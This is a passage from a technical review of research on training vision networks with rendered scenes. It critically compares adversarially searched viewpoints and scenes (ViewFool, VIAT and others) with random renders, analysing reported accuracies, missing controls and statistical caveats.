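The training recipe may also have limited how much of the gain carried over to new objects. The renders had their own classes, so the network learned to put an overturned bus in a different class from the buses in ImageNet's photographs. The scoring accepted either label, but nothing in the training connected the two. If the renders had gone into the existing school-bus class, which already contains many different buses, more of the gain might have carried over.

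Another possible explanation is that AlexNet was an old network. According to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), very large networks trained on very large datasets, such as SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, are "quite robust to unusual poses". Yet *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* lists SWAG among the networks that are "systematically brittle" on such images, along with most of the vision-language models of 2024; Gemini 1.5 was the exception. Neither result shows whether training a network on one bus in every pose would help it recognise a different bus. A network trained on billions of photographs may recognise an overturned bus because some of those photographs showed one.

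### More objects

Alcorn and colleagues suspected that many more 3D objects would help, but they knew of no public collection that was both large and realistic. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) got more objects by giving up realistic surfaces. They took 40 objects in each of 11 classes from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models, gave them all the same plain material, and rendered each one 1,000 times with random cameras and lights.

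ResNet-18, a fairly small standard classifier, correctly labelled 75% of new renders of the objects it was trained on and 70% of renders of ten new objects per class. The largest gap between old and new objects across the seven networks tested was 8 percentage points, compared with more than 80 in the AlexNet experiment. The three transformers, a newer type of network, had no gap, but their accuracy was only 58 to 65%.

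The two experiments differ in more than the number of objects. This one had 11 classes instead of 1,030 and no photographs in the training data, and its objects had a plain material, so the networks couldn't recognise them by their paint. Even so, training on random renders of 40 objects per class carried over almost completely to new objects, which supports the conjecture.

These accuracies are averages over random views, and a search could still find errors near views that a network labels correctly. Madan and colleagues started from renders that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and moved only the camera. They found an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. Changing only the lights produced an error in 42% of cases. For the transformers, which did equally well on old and new objects, the camera search found an error in 85 to 86% of cases. So even when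 average accuracy carries over to new objects, there may be an error near most of the views that a network gets right.

Madan and colleagues conclude that adding such errors to the training data doesn't remove them. Their experiment used lists of 100 random numbers in two classes. After they added 20,000 adversarial lists to 100,000 ordinary ones, the search for errors still succeeded every time. Because the experiment used no images, it provides little evidence about rendered scenes.

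### More combinations

Rendering every object in every pose takes a lot of compute. Rendering only some objects in some poses would take less, but it relies on the network to combine what it has learned. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks can do this in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They used grids with a row for each class and a column for each viewpoint. One grid held renders of five car models from five ranges of angles, and another held photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

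They kept some cells of the grid for testing and trained on a varying number of the others, with the total number of images fixed. Training on more cells raised accuracy on the test cells and lowered it somewhat on the training cells. The improvement remained even when each added viewpoint was further from the test viewpoints than the last, so having seen a similar angle does not explain it. But the test cells contained new combinations of object and viewpoint, not new objects. In the car renders, the network had already seen every test car from another side.

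Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much of the grid a network has to train on, using simple images with two labelled properties, such as shape and colour. After training on 25 to 75% of the combinations, ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, reached 60 to 80% accuracy on the rest. It passed 90% on most datasets only after training on more than 75% of the combinations. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test data.

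With four times as many images but no new combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations. In the training images, each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. For example, if every square is red, a network can identify squares by their colour, and more pictures of red squares won't correct this. The AlexNet experiment had the same problem, since each new class contained only one object.

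Under ideal conditions a network needs far fewer combinations. Inside a network, each image becomes a list of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$. Suppose this list is always the sum of one part for the class and another for the pose. The list for an overturned bus then follows from three pictures that contain no overturned bus:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{bus, overturned}} = \mathbf{u}_{\text{bus, upright}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{car, overturned}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{car, upright}}$$

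Uselis and colleagues prove that if the parts add up exactly and are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each class and each pose are enough to get all the others right. Networks they trained from scratch came close to this structure only after seeing more than 75% of the combinations. Large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINO partly have this structure. The best of them exceeded 90% accuracy on some properties in every dataset, but none got everything right.

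Solid objects pose a further difficulty because a new view can reveal a surface that no earlier view showed. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 aeroplanes apart. Between 10 and 40 planes appeared in every orientation during training, and the rest appeared only in a narrow range. As the number of planes shown in every orientation increased, the networks got better at recognising the others in new orientations, even though the total number of images stayed the same. Cars and abstract block shapes gave similar results.

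Most of the improvement was in rotations that turn the picture like the hand of a clock and show no new part of the object. An upside-down bus seen from the front is an example, but a bus seen from below is not. If the result holds for buses, seeing other buses from below would do little to help a network identify a particular bus from that side. But recognizing that an object is a bus should be easier than telling buses apart, because it requires only the features that the undersides of buses share, which the network can learn from other buses.

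### What a fair test needs

A fair test splits the data by object, so that all renders of an object are in either the training set or the test set. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* splits the objects in each of its 100 classes 9 to 1 between the two sets. Copies of one 3D model in different colours should go in the same set, or the test may include shapes the network was trained on.

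The number of held-out objects matters more than the number of renders. Testing one bus in a million poses gives a precise accuracy for that bus only. If accuracy varies between objects with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over seven objects has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{7}$, or 7.6 points. With the 110 new objects that Madan and colleagues used, it would be 1.9 points. Researchers with few objects can repeat the experiment with different ones held out. Cooper and colleagues similarly ran each experiment five times, each time choosing at random which planes to show in full.

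Results should also be reported for each class. A network could raise its average score by learning to recognize umbrellas and street signs while still missing every jeep, and jeeps matter more for a driving system. Each class then needs several held-out objects, because a low score on a single bus could mean either that the training failed or that the bus is unusual. Testing the held-out objects in ordinary views first would help distinguish these explanations.

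## Whether worst-case scenes teach more than random ones

Madan and colleagues trained networks to recognise new objects using random renders alone. So when a model improves after training on adversarial scenes, the whole gain may come from extra renders of the right objects rather than from the search for worst-case scenes.

A search can add more failures when the model rarely fails. Suppose a detector misses the bus in 2% of the allowed scenes. Then 1,000 random renders contain about 20 failures, while a search can return up to 1,000, or 50 times as many. In general, if the model fails on a share $p$ of scenes, a search can supply up to $1/p$ times as many failures as random drawing. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, Inception-v3 mislabelled about 97% of random poses, so a search could supply at most about 1.03 times as many failures.

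The ratio is largest where average accuracy has the least room to improve. A detector that fails on 2% of random scenes can improve by at most 2 percentage points on random scenes, no matter how good the search is. Those 2 points matter if the scenes it fails on are dangerous or if an attacker can choose them.

Training on rare scenes also carries the opposite risk of teaching the wrong frequencies. Suppose the ordinary training data contains 100 distant yellow shapes, 90 buses and 10 trailers, that can't be told apart in the images. The best answer is "bus", which is wrong for the trailers, so a search for failures returns trailers. If someone adds 90 of them to the data, trailers outnumber buses 100 to 90, the best answer becomes "trailer", and the model is now wrong about nine in ten of these shapes on the road. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes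 a remedy for a related problem, that many adversarial examples are unrelated to the images a model will process in use. It combines the search for errors with a second signal that steers the images towards the target conditions.

Random scenes are a strong alternative to worst-case ones. In domain randomisation, a program samples scene parameters uniformly from fixed ranges, often with deliberately unrealistic textures, in the hope that a real photograph will look like one more variation to the trained model. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), a detector trained on such renders and then on real street photographs did better than one trained on the photographs alone. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026) still uses the method, varying lighting, pose, overlap and camera position within ranges set in advance.

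### Collecting a detector's failures

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds a data augmentation loop around SqueezeDet, an object detector for driving. Its image generator pastes up to three cars, from a library of 36, onto one of 35 road backgrounds. Fourteen numbers control which pictures are used, where the cars go, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The images are flat collages, although the cars shrink with distance as they would in a 3D scene.

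In each pass through the loop, a sampler chooses the 14 numbers, the generator draws the picture and records the correct boxes, and the detector predicts where the boxes should be. A picture counts as a failure if fewer than 75% of the predicted boxes are right (precision) or the detector finds fewer than 75% of the cars (recall). The program adds failures to a new training set and writes their settings into an error table, with a row for each failure and columns for features such as car model, background and brightness. Once there are enough failures, the researchers retrain the detector on the old data plus the new set and can start again.

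The error table is meant to show what the failures have in common. For unordered features, such as the background, the program counts how often combinations occur. Among 500 failures, 13 showed a white car driving away on a forest road while the other cars faced the camera. For ordered features, such as brightness, the program finds the direction in which the failures spread most. Dreossi and colleagues interpret this direction inconsistently. They first explain that a setting with a large value in it hardly matters to the failure, but then conclude from large values that the detector is sensitive to those settings.

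The table helped find failures. Uniform random sampling found 103 in 10,000 tries, and sampling restricted to the suspicious settings found 329. But Halton sampling, which only spreads its draws evenly, found 287 without the table.

The training comparison started from 1,500 synthetic images and added 750 failures. The control used standard augmentation, which cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original images. On a mixed test set of failures, precision was 0.64 for the original detector, 0.70 after standard augmentation, 0.77 after training on failures found by random sampling and 0.80 after training on those found by Halton sampling. Recall rose from 0.76 to 0.81 with standard augmentation and to 0.88 with either set of failures.

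However, cropping and blurring add no new arrangements of cars, so the gain could come from new scenes rather than from failures. The experiment lacked a control using 750 unfiltered random collages, which would have contained seven or eight failures at a rate of about one in 100. The test also somewhat favours any retrained detector, because the test images are ones that the original detector got wrong.

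Dreossi and colleagues report that 250 images chosen with the error table worked about as well as 750 random failures. But in another of their experiments, 255 random failures gave a precision of 0.82 on that experiment's test set and 750 gave 0.80, which suggests that about 250 images were enough even without the error table.

They then repeated the loop. Generating the first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing effort as an informal measure of assurance. The experiment sampled scenes uniformly at random, so it shows that random scenes fooled the detector less and less often, but not what a directed search would find. Precision on the first round's failures reached 0.86 after the second round but was at most 0.84 after the third, so old errors did not stay fixed. Precision on ordinary test images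 stayed at 0.98 or above throughout, so the added failures did no visible harm there. All the training and test images came from the same generator, and none were photographs.

### Searching against sampling

Jain and colleagues compared gradient searches with random sampling, using 3D models from 12 ShapeNet classes. One search moved each parameter by a fixed step in the direction that raised the loss. Another took steps proportional to the slope, within a limit, and a third looked for the smallest change that caused an error. Each search ran for five steps and changed both the object's pose and its mesh vertices. For the sampling controls, they drew five rotations for each image, either within 17 degrees (narrow) or within 43 degrees (wide), and left the mesh unchanged.

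| Source of the renders | VGG-16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Search, fixed steps | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Search, steps proportional to slope | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Search, smallest change | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Random, narrow | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Random, wide | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Halton, narrow | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| Halton, wide | 27.4% | 38.3% |

Wide Halton sampling lowered accuracy on both networks more than any of the searches did, and wide random sampling came close to the best search. Widening the range from 17 to 43 degrees lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 25 points under random sampling and 48 under Halton sampling. The range therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between searching and sampling.

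The controls also involved a small search, because Jain and colleagues kept a rotation that the network mislabelled if any of the five was mislabelled. VGG-16's 58.2% is therefore the share of images it labelled correctly under all five rotations, and its accuracy on a single random rotation must be higher. If $a$ is the probability that it labels a given image correctly under one random rotation, the probability that it does so under five independent rotations is $a^5$. The average of $a^5$ over images is 0.582, so the average of $a$ is between 0.58 and $0.582^{1/5} \approx 0.90$.

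Jain and colleagues claim a fivefold saving in trials over sampling without counting the five steps in each of their searches, every one of which requires a render and a gradient calculation. When the fixed-step search could change only the pose, VGG-16 kept 61.5% accuracy, so five gradient steps lowered accuracy slightly less than the worst of five random rotations did.

Jain and colleagues estimated how useful the images would be for training by calculating an "information worth". They grouped images by the label the network gave them and measured how mixed the true labels were in each group, with less weight on unrealistic images. If every image labelled "car" shows a car, that group scores zero. Wide Halton samples scored 1.11 on VGG-16, compared with 0.96 for the best search. However, the score measures how much the network confuses classes before retraining, and images that cause confusion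 are not necessarily useful for training.

Only retraining can show whether worst-case scenes improve a network more than random ones, and Jain and colleagues retrained on worst-case examples without a random set for comparison. They replaced half of the training images with examples from one search, then ran all three searches again on the retrained VGG-16. Its accuracy under these new attacks was 80 to 92%, compared with 48 to 69% for the original network on the same small test set. Accuracy on unaltered renders went from 99.1% to between 97.8% and 99.1%. All the attacks changed pose and mesh, so they tested only the kinds of change the network had trained on. Retraining on searched examples can work, but random rotations might have worked just as well.

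ResNet-50 gained much less. Under the slope-proportional search, its accuracy was 33% after training on fixed-step examples and 57% and 59% after training on the other two kinds, compared with 61% for the original ResNet-50 on a larger test set. Under the fixed-step search, retraining raised accuracy in two of the three cases, from 47% to 73% and 77%. The searches against ResNet-50 also took steps about three times as large as those against VGG-16, so the two networks were tested over different ranges.

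Jain and colleagues replaced a quarter of the synthetic street images used to train the SqueezeDet detector with adversarial ones. Its mAP rose from 0.66 to 0.73 on adversarial scenes but fell from 0.99 to 0.85 on ordinary ones. They ran no control with random scenes here either, so the drop on ordinary scenes could come from the adversarial scenes themselves or from something else about the retraining.

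### A control with fresh random renders

Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter (2023) made the missing comparison in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*. They used 3D models of 56 traffic signs and let each scene parameter move by 20% of its full range. Depending on the setting, a search could change either 7 parameters, for the camera's pose and the light's position, or 17, including the light's colour and the sign's shininess.

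Turning a sign slightly can suddenly expose background, which makes the loss jump and a gradient search get stuck. The method, ASD, combines a gradient search with an evolution strategy. It draws seven sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution, improves each with three gradient steps, and scores the results by their loss. The distribution then moves towards the best ones and changes shape to follow the directions in which they lie. After eight rounds, which take about 225 evaluations, the classifier trains on the worst scene found. The search is repeated throughout training, so the set of scenes is refreshed.

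The control classifier trained on new random renders at every step. Another variant drew 225 random scenes and trained on the worst. The table gives accuracy under a much longer search, which used about 15,000 evaluations per image with 7 parameters and about 50,000 with 17 parameters.

| Training images | 7 parameters | 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random renders | 45% | 20% |
| Worst of 225 random draws | 73% | 31% |
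| Random draws plus gradient steps | 80% | 55% |
| Evolution strategy without gradients | 89% | 38% |
| ASD | 89% | 63% |

The original classifier scored 27% under the 7-parameter test. Training on random renders therefore accounts for 18 of the 62 points that ASD gained, and keeping the worst of 225 random draws adds another 28. That step changes only which renders the classifier trains on, so it is good evidence that choosing bad scenes matters. With 17 parameters, random draws are less likely to hit the worst combinations, so the gradients become more important.

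The 17-parameter test used ASD as the attacker, which might favour a classifier trained with ASD. Venkatesh and colleagues also tested with an attacker that used random draws plus gradient steps. Classifiers trained with either method scored 73% on that test, compared with 35% for one trained on random renders. The searches beat random renders in both tests, though the order among them changed.

The control had as many fresh images as it could use, though the searches took about 225 times as much work per training image. Clean accuracy fell from 95% before adversarial training to 93% after it. The test scenes used one held-out configuration of each sign, so the classifier had trained on all the signs, and a mistake on one sign lowers accuracy by almost 2 percentage points. More importantly, the score measures accuracy in the worst scene a search can find, which is the kind of scene adversarial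 training uses. Training on random renders might still work as well for ordinary scenes.

### When there are enough random renders

In *VADRA*, Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018) instead measured average accuracy on real footage. They built 3D models of two places filmed by surveillance cameras and trained a car detector on renders of each. A program divided the ground into cells and learned where to put cars, people and distracting objects to make the detector's boxes inaccurate. It favoured places far from the camera and cars cut off by the edge of the picture. The random control placed objects evenly. The scores are average precision for cars in 5,000 real images from each place, on the same scale as mAP.

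| Training images | Place 1 | Place 2 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, a general photograph collection | 0.929 | 0.855 |
| 5,000 random renders | 0.965 | 0.881 |
| 5,000 adversarial renders | 0.976 | 0.947 |
| 10,000 random renders | 0.989 | 0.976 |
| 10,000 adversarial renders | 0.982 | 0.964 |

With 5,000 images, the adversarial renders were better, especially at the second location, where many cars are partly out of view. With 10,000, the random renders were slightly better at both locations. Khirodkar and colleagues explain that a render holds about ten objects on average, so 10,000 random ones contain enough of the hard cases. This fits the failure-rate example. A search supplies rare scenes sooner, but once a random set has enough of them, adding more helps little and takes up space that ordinary scenes could fill.

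The detector trained on 10,000 random renders also beat the one trained on 5,000 adversarial renders. The adversarial method renders one batch to train the detector and another to train the program that places the objects. If the count of 5,000 excludes the second batch, and the two batches are the same size, the adversarial method used as many renders as the larger random set and produced a worse detector.

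In another of their experiments, the program controlled only which of 12 kinds of object to render, and the test used real photographs. Mean accuracy rose from 25.5% with random classes to 27.1% when the program chose them, though the effect varied by class. Accuracy rose from 3% to 12% for bicycles and from 3% to 10% for trucks, but fell from 48% to 40% for aeroplanes and from 55% to 48% for trains. Aligning the training with unlabelled photographs like those in the test made a far larger difference, raising mean accuracy to 47.6% with random classes and 50.5% with adversarially chosen ones.

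Results from robot control are more favourable to hard cases, though they concern physics rather than images. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft with engine strengths between 8 and 20, where weaker engines made landing harder. Training only on strengths from 8 to 11 gave better landings over the whole range than training evenly on all strengths. The paper's method finds such settings by looking for ones where the program behaves differently than in a reference setting, and it shifts to other settings as the program improves. When the task was to push a puck with a robot arm, the method beat uniform sampling in all but one region of the test settings.

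Training a vision network on difficult scenes does not guarantee that it will handle easier ones. A network can learn to recognise a bus from below and still fail to recognise it from the front.

### Generated images chosen by the model's own errors

Researchers have also tried this idea with diffusion models instead of 3D scenes. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that the generated images often differ from photographs and can make a classifier worse if added indiscriminately to its training data.

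Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained classifiers on generated images alone. The classifier trains on a first batch until its accuracy on real validation photographs stops rising. A diffusion model then generates more images, steered towards those about which the current classifier is unsure. The measure of doubt is the entropy of its predictions,

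$$H = -\sum_y f(y \mid x)\,\log f(y \mid x)$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to class $y$ for image $x$. An image that gets 98% for "bus" and 2% for "truck" has an entropy of 0.10, and one that gets 50% for each has 0.69. High entropy is a milder target than an adversarial scene, because a network that is confidently wrong has low entropy.

The alternative is to generate a large random set and discard the easy images. If 2% are worth keeping, each image used requires generating 50. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that steering took up to five times less computation than this. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, their classifier did better than earlier work while using an eighth as many generated images and 30% fewer training steps. It also outscored a classifier trained on 13 million unsteered images while using a tenth as many. Unlike the traffic-sign result, these gains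 are in ordinary accuracy on photographs, so choosing difficult images can also improve average performance, at least when the model has no real training images.

They support this with a mathematical analysis of a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. In the analysis, training on points near the boundary gives higher accuracy from fewer examples, and those points have the correct labels by definition. An image from a diffusion model may not match its label, because a model asked for a bus that the classifier might take for a truck may draw a truck. A 3D scene at least records which object the program put there.

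In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) reduce this danger by starting from labelled training images. They pick the 30 to 40% that a classifier doesn't learn early in training, and generate variants that keep the content and change the noise. Adding variants of only these images consistently gave higher accuracy than adding variants of the whole set, with improvements of up to 2.8%.

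## Training against adversarial viewpoints

Venkatesh and colleagues showed that searched scenes can beat random ones, but they tested only renders of traffic signs that the classifier had already trained on. Researchers at Beihang and Tsinghua universities have made the same comparison with held-out objects and with photographs. They started with an attack, *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022), in which they fitted a NeRF to each of 100 synthetic objects and searched for a region of camera positions from which ResNet-50 mislabelled the render. ResNet-50 mislabelled 98% of the objects from the centre of the region. It still mislabelled 91% when they rendered the original 3D models from the same viewpoints, so faults in the NeRFs explain few of the errors. They also photographed eight real objects with a phone, searched the resulting NeRFs, and filmed each object from around the viewpoint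 they had found. ResNet-50 mislabelled 81 to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects and none for the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. They then rendered 10,000 adversarial views of the synthetic objects as a test set, ImageNet-V, on which none of 40 classifiers reached 50% accuracy. They did not propose a defence, and their search took about 11 GPU hours per object, including the NeRF, which was too slow to repeat during training.

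### How the training works

A year later, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* introduced a defence called viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended VIAT to more networks and added a mathematical guarantee in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*.

The researchers first collected 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes, and named the collection IM3D. They took pictures of each object from the upper hemisphere and fitted a NeRF to them using Instant-NGP, a much faster variant. They put nine objects per class in the training set and held out the tenth.

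Six numbers set the camera's position and orientation. The camera starts four units from the object and can rotate through a full circle on one axis, by up to 30 degrees either way on another, and between 20 and 160 degrees on the third. It can also move up to one unit nearer or farther and half a unit in the other two directions. Dong and colleagues chose these limits to keep the objects recognisable to people. An ordinary view is at about 65 degrees on the third axis. If 90 degrees is level with the object, the range includes views from well below it. Pictures from the upper hemisphere don't cover those views, so the NeRF has to extrapolate. But the 98% and 91% in the ViewFool experiment came from the same range, which suggests that this extrapolation causes few of the errors.

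VIAT searches for a distribution of bad viewpoints for each object, where Alcorn and colleagues searched for one pose at a time. With $p_i$ for the distribution of object $i$, $R_i$ for its NeRF and $W$ for the classifier's weights, the problem is

$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{p_i}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_W(R_i(v)),\,y_i)\big]+\lambda\,H(p_i)\Big]$$

The first term is the classifier's average loss over viewpoints $v$ drawn from $p_i$. The second is the entropy, $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(v)]$, which measures how spread out the distribution is.

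The entropy term keeps the distribution from collapsing onto a single viewpoint. Without it, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst viewpoint, because an average loss can't exceed the largest loss it includes. Suppose a sofa has two bad viewpoints, with losses of 3.000 and 2.995. Choosing only the worse one gives a total of 3.000. An even split has an average loss of 2.9975 and an entropy of 0.693, so with $\lambda = 0.01$, the value the researchers used, its total is 3.004, which is higher. In the ViewFool experiments, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 increased the spread on the full-circle axis from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, while the share of sampled views that fooled ResNet-50 fell only from 92.0% to 88.8%.

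Dong and colleagues give two practical reasons for seeking a range of adversarial viewpoints instead of a single one. First, nobody can place a real camera at exactly the computed position, so a useful adversarial viewpoint has to work from nearby positions too. Second, a fault in the NeRF might fool the classifier from one position but is unlikely to do so across a whole region.

**The mixture.** ViewFool describes the bad viewpoints with a single bell curve, which can only cover one region. A sofa may be hard to recognise from behind and from below but easy from the positions in between. VIAT's search, GMVFool, uses a weighted mixture of 15 bell curves:

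$$p(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{15}\omega_k\,\mathcal{N}(u;\,\mu_k,\sigma_k^2), \qquad v = a\tanh(u)+b$$

To draw a viewpoint, the program picks curve $k$ with probability $\omega_k$, draws six numbers from it, and converts each number $u$ to a camera setting, $a\tanh(u) + b$. The function $\tanh$ keeps values between −1 and 1, and $a$ and $b$ scale and shift them to the permitted range. For the axis that covers a full circle, $a$ is 180 degrees and $b$ is zero, so $u = 0.5$ gives 83 degrees and $u = 3$ gives 179 degrees.

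The search adjusts the centre, width and weight of every curve. NeRFs are differentiable, but Dong and colleagues calculated that tracing gradients through a 400 by 400 pixel render would need more than 300 gigabytes of GPU memory. Both searches therefore use natural evolution strategies, which need only the loss for each sampled viewpoint. A curve whose viewpoints cause a high average loss gains weight. If an object has fewer than 15 bad regions, some curves overlap or fade out.

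Ruan and colleagues compared the two searches on ResNet-50. With five curves, GMVFool found viewpoints that fooled the classifier 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for ViewFool. GMVFool's entropy was −0.69, and ViewFool's was −10.14. At face value, this difference means GMVFool's viewpoints fill a volume about 13,000 times as large, or are a little under five times as spread out in each of the six parameters. On a GPU, GMVFool took three minutes per object and ViewFool took eight hours.

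Before fine-tuning, the classifier trains on ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes. In the first epoch of fine-tuning, the program runs 50 search steps for each training object, sampling 100 viewpoints per step. In each later epoch, it runs ten more steps for one randomly chosen object per class and leaves the other objects' viewpoint distributions unchanged. The first epoch therefore needs 4.5 million renders, and each later epoch needs 100,000, a ninth of what updating all 900 objects would take. Over 60 epochs, the search uses about 10.4 million renders.

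The set of viewpoints is therefore only partly refreshed. An object goes nine epochs on average before an update, so some of its viewpoints may have become easy by then. The researchers argue that a wide distribution of viewpoints stays useful longer than a single one.

As training continued, the viewpoint distributions became less varied and the classifier started to overfit to them. The researchers had noticed that different sofas are hard to recognise from similar directions. The program therefore draws the viewpoint for half of the adversarial renders from the distribution of another object in the same class. A viewpoint found for one sofa may be easy for another, so part of the training data is less adversarial than the formula implies. But the classifier trains on directions that are hard across the whole class, which it needs to recognise held-out objects.

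Training mixes each adversarial render with 32 ordinary ImageNet photographs, so renders make up about 3% of the data. If an epoch passes once through the roughly 120,000 photographs of the 100 classes, it includes about 3,750 renders, or four per training object. The whole training would then use about 225,000 adversarial renders. The search makes about 46 renders for each of these, compared with 1,800 for each of Alcorn and colleagues' poses.

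### Accuracy on held-out objects

The researchers trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer, with VIAT and compared VIAT with two forms of ordinary augmentation. One added renders from the usual viewpoints for each class, such as hot dogs from above. The other added renders of the training objects from random viewpoints. The "ViewFool" and "GMVFool" columns give accuracy on adversarial viewpoints found by each search.

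| Training | ResNet-50: photographs | ViewFool | GMVFool | ViT-B/16: photographs | ViewFool | GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.28% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 25.70% | 29.10% |
| Plus usual views | 85.76% | 16.52% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 43.32% | 46.48% |
| Plus random renders | 85.82% | 34.80% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 62.03% | 67.34% |
| VIAT using ViewFool | 85.66% | 55.12% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 79.53% | 82.03% |
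| VIAT using GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.84% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 82.81% | 83.13% |

VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy on GMVFool's viewpoints by 51 points. Random renders alone, the control, raised it by 25, so the search accounts for about half of the gain. ViT-B/16, the better network, gained 54 points, of which random renders gave 38, or about 70%. It benefited more from random views than ResNet-50 did, though the search still added 16 points. Random renders more than doubled the accuracy of one network and more than tripled that of the other, so the researchers' conclusion that they have "great limitations" understates their effect.

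Clean accuracy barely changed. ResNet-50 gained 0.10 points and ViT-B/16 lost 0.32, equivalent to five and 16 photographs out of 5,000, since ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class. The training avoided the loss that usually follows adversarial training on pixels, perhaps partly because renders make up so little of the data.

The test set has 100 held-out objects, compared with seven in the AlexNet experiment. If a network recognised each object either from every adversarial viewpoint or from none, the standard error of an average over 100 objects would be at most about 5 points. The 26-point difference between VIAT and random renders on ResNet-50 is well beyond that, and the 16-point difference on ViT-B/16 probably is too. But each class has only one held-out object, so the experiment can't show which classes improved.

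The way the researchers chose the settings may also have favoured VIAT slightly. They picked 15 curves and a sharing probability of one half by comparing accuracy under GMVFool after training. Their split has no validation set, so they probably chose these values on the same 100 objects they used for the final comparison.

The mixture matters less than the search. On GMVFool's viewpoints, training with GMVFool instead of ViewFool added 0.9 points for ResNet-50 and 1.1 for ViT-B/16, gains too small to distinguish from chance with 100 objects. The researchers attribute ViewFool's lower scores to overfitting to one attack, but the ResNet-50 trained on ViewFool's viewpoints scored lower on new ViewFool viewpoints (55%) than on GMVFool's (59%), the opposite of what overfitting to ViewFool would produce. GMVFool's speed is a clearer advantage because it makes repeated searches practical.

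### Accuracy outside the training renders

All the tests so far used NeRF renders of IM3D objects. The researchers also tested ResNet-50 on seven other image collections, keeping only the classes that overlap with their own. They reported the result for random renders for each collection.

| Test set | Images | Photographs only | Plus random renders | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Photographs of household objects at odd angles | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |
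| ImageNet-A | Photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong | 19.03% | 18.65% | 20.32% |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other depictions | 45.06% | 45.09% | 46.51% |
| OOWL | Photographs of objects from several angles | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% |
| CO3D | Frames from videos filmed around objects | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| MIRO | Photographs of objects from all around | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
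| ImageNet-V | NeRF renders from ViewFool's viewpoints | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |

VIAT did best on all seven, but five of the gains over standard training are between 0.7 and 1.5 points. Among the photographic datasets, only MIRO had a larger gain, of 8.5 points. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* reports that MIRO covers viewpoints over a full sphere, unlike CO3D and OOWL. MIRO therefore has more of the unusual views that VIAT trains on. It is also small, with 120 objects in 12 classes before the researchers removed the classes that didn't overlap.

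Random renders changed accuracy on photographs by less than half a point on every set except MIRO, where they added 1.4 points. On the held-out renders, they had supplied half of the gain or more. The gain on photographs was much smaller, and nearly all of it came from the adversarial viewpoints.

Differences of about one point may be unreliable. Their consistency across seven sets is weaker evidence than it seems because all seven results come from the same trained network, and an unusually good training run would raise several scores together. However, VIAT was slightly less accurate than the random-render control on ordinary photographs, so a generally better network doesn't explain the results well. Repeating the training with different random seeds would help show whether the differences are repeatable.

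The researchers also tested on frames from Objectron, a collection of videos filmed around everyday objects in ordinary surroundings. The gains ranged from half a point to more than five points, but the researchers did not compare them with gains from training on random renders.

| Object | Photographs only | VIAT |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe | 76.28% | 76.73% |
| Camera | 81.42% | 86.93% |
| Mug | 97.67% | 99.07% |
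| Chair | 38.82% | 39.75% |
| Computer | 60.19% | 63.40% |

Even among renders, the gain depends on the dataset. VIAT raised accuracy by 51 points on adversarial views of held-out IM3D objects but by 11 on ImageNet-V. Dong and colleagues found ImageNet-V's viewpoints by attacking another ResNet-50, so those viewpoints may be less damaging to the network that VIAT started from, which already classified 28% of the images correctly. Another possible explanation is that IM3D objects share features, such as the style of their materials, that a classifier can learn and that other objects lack.

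### The ImageNet-V+ benchmark

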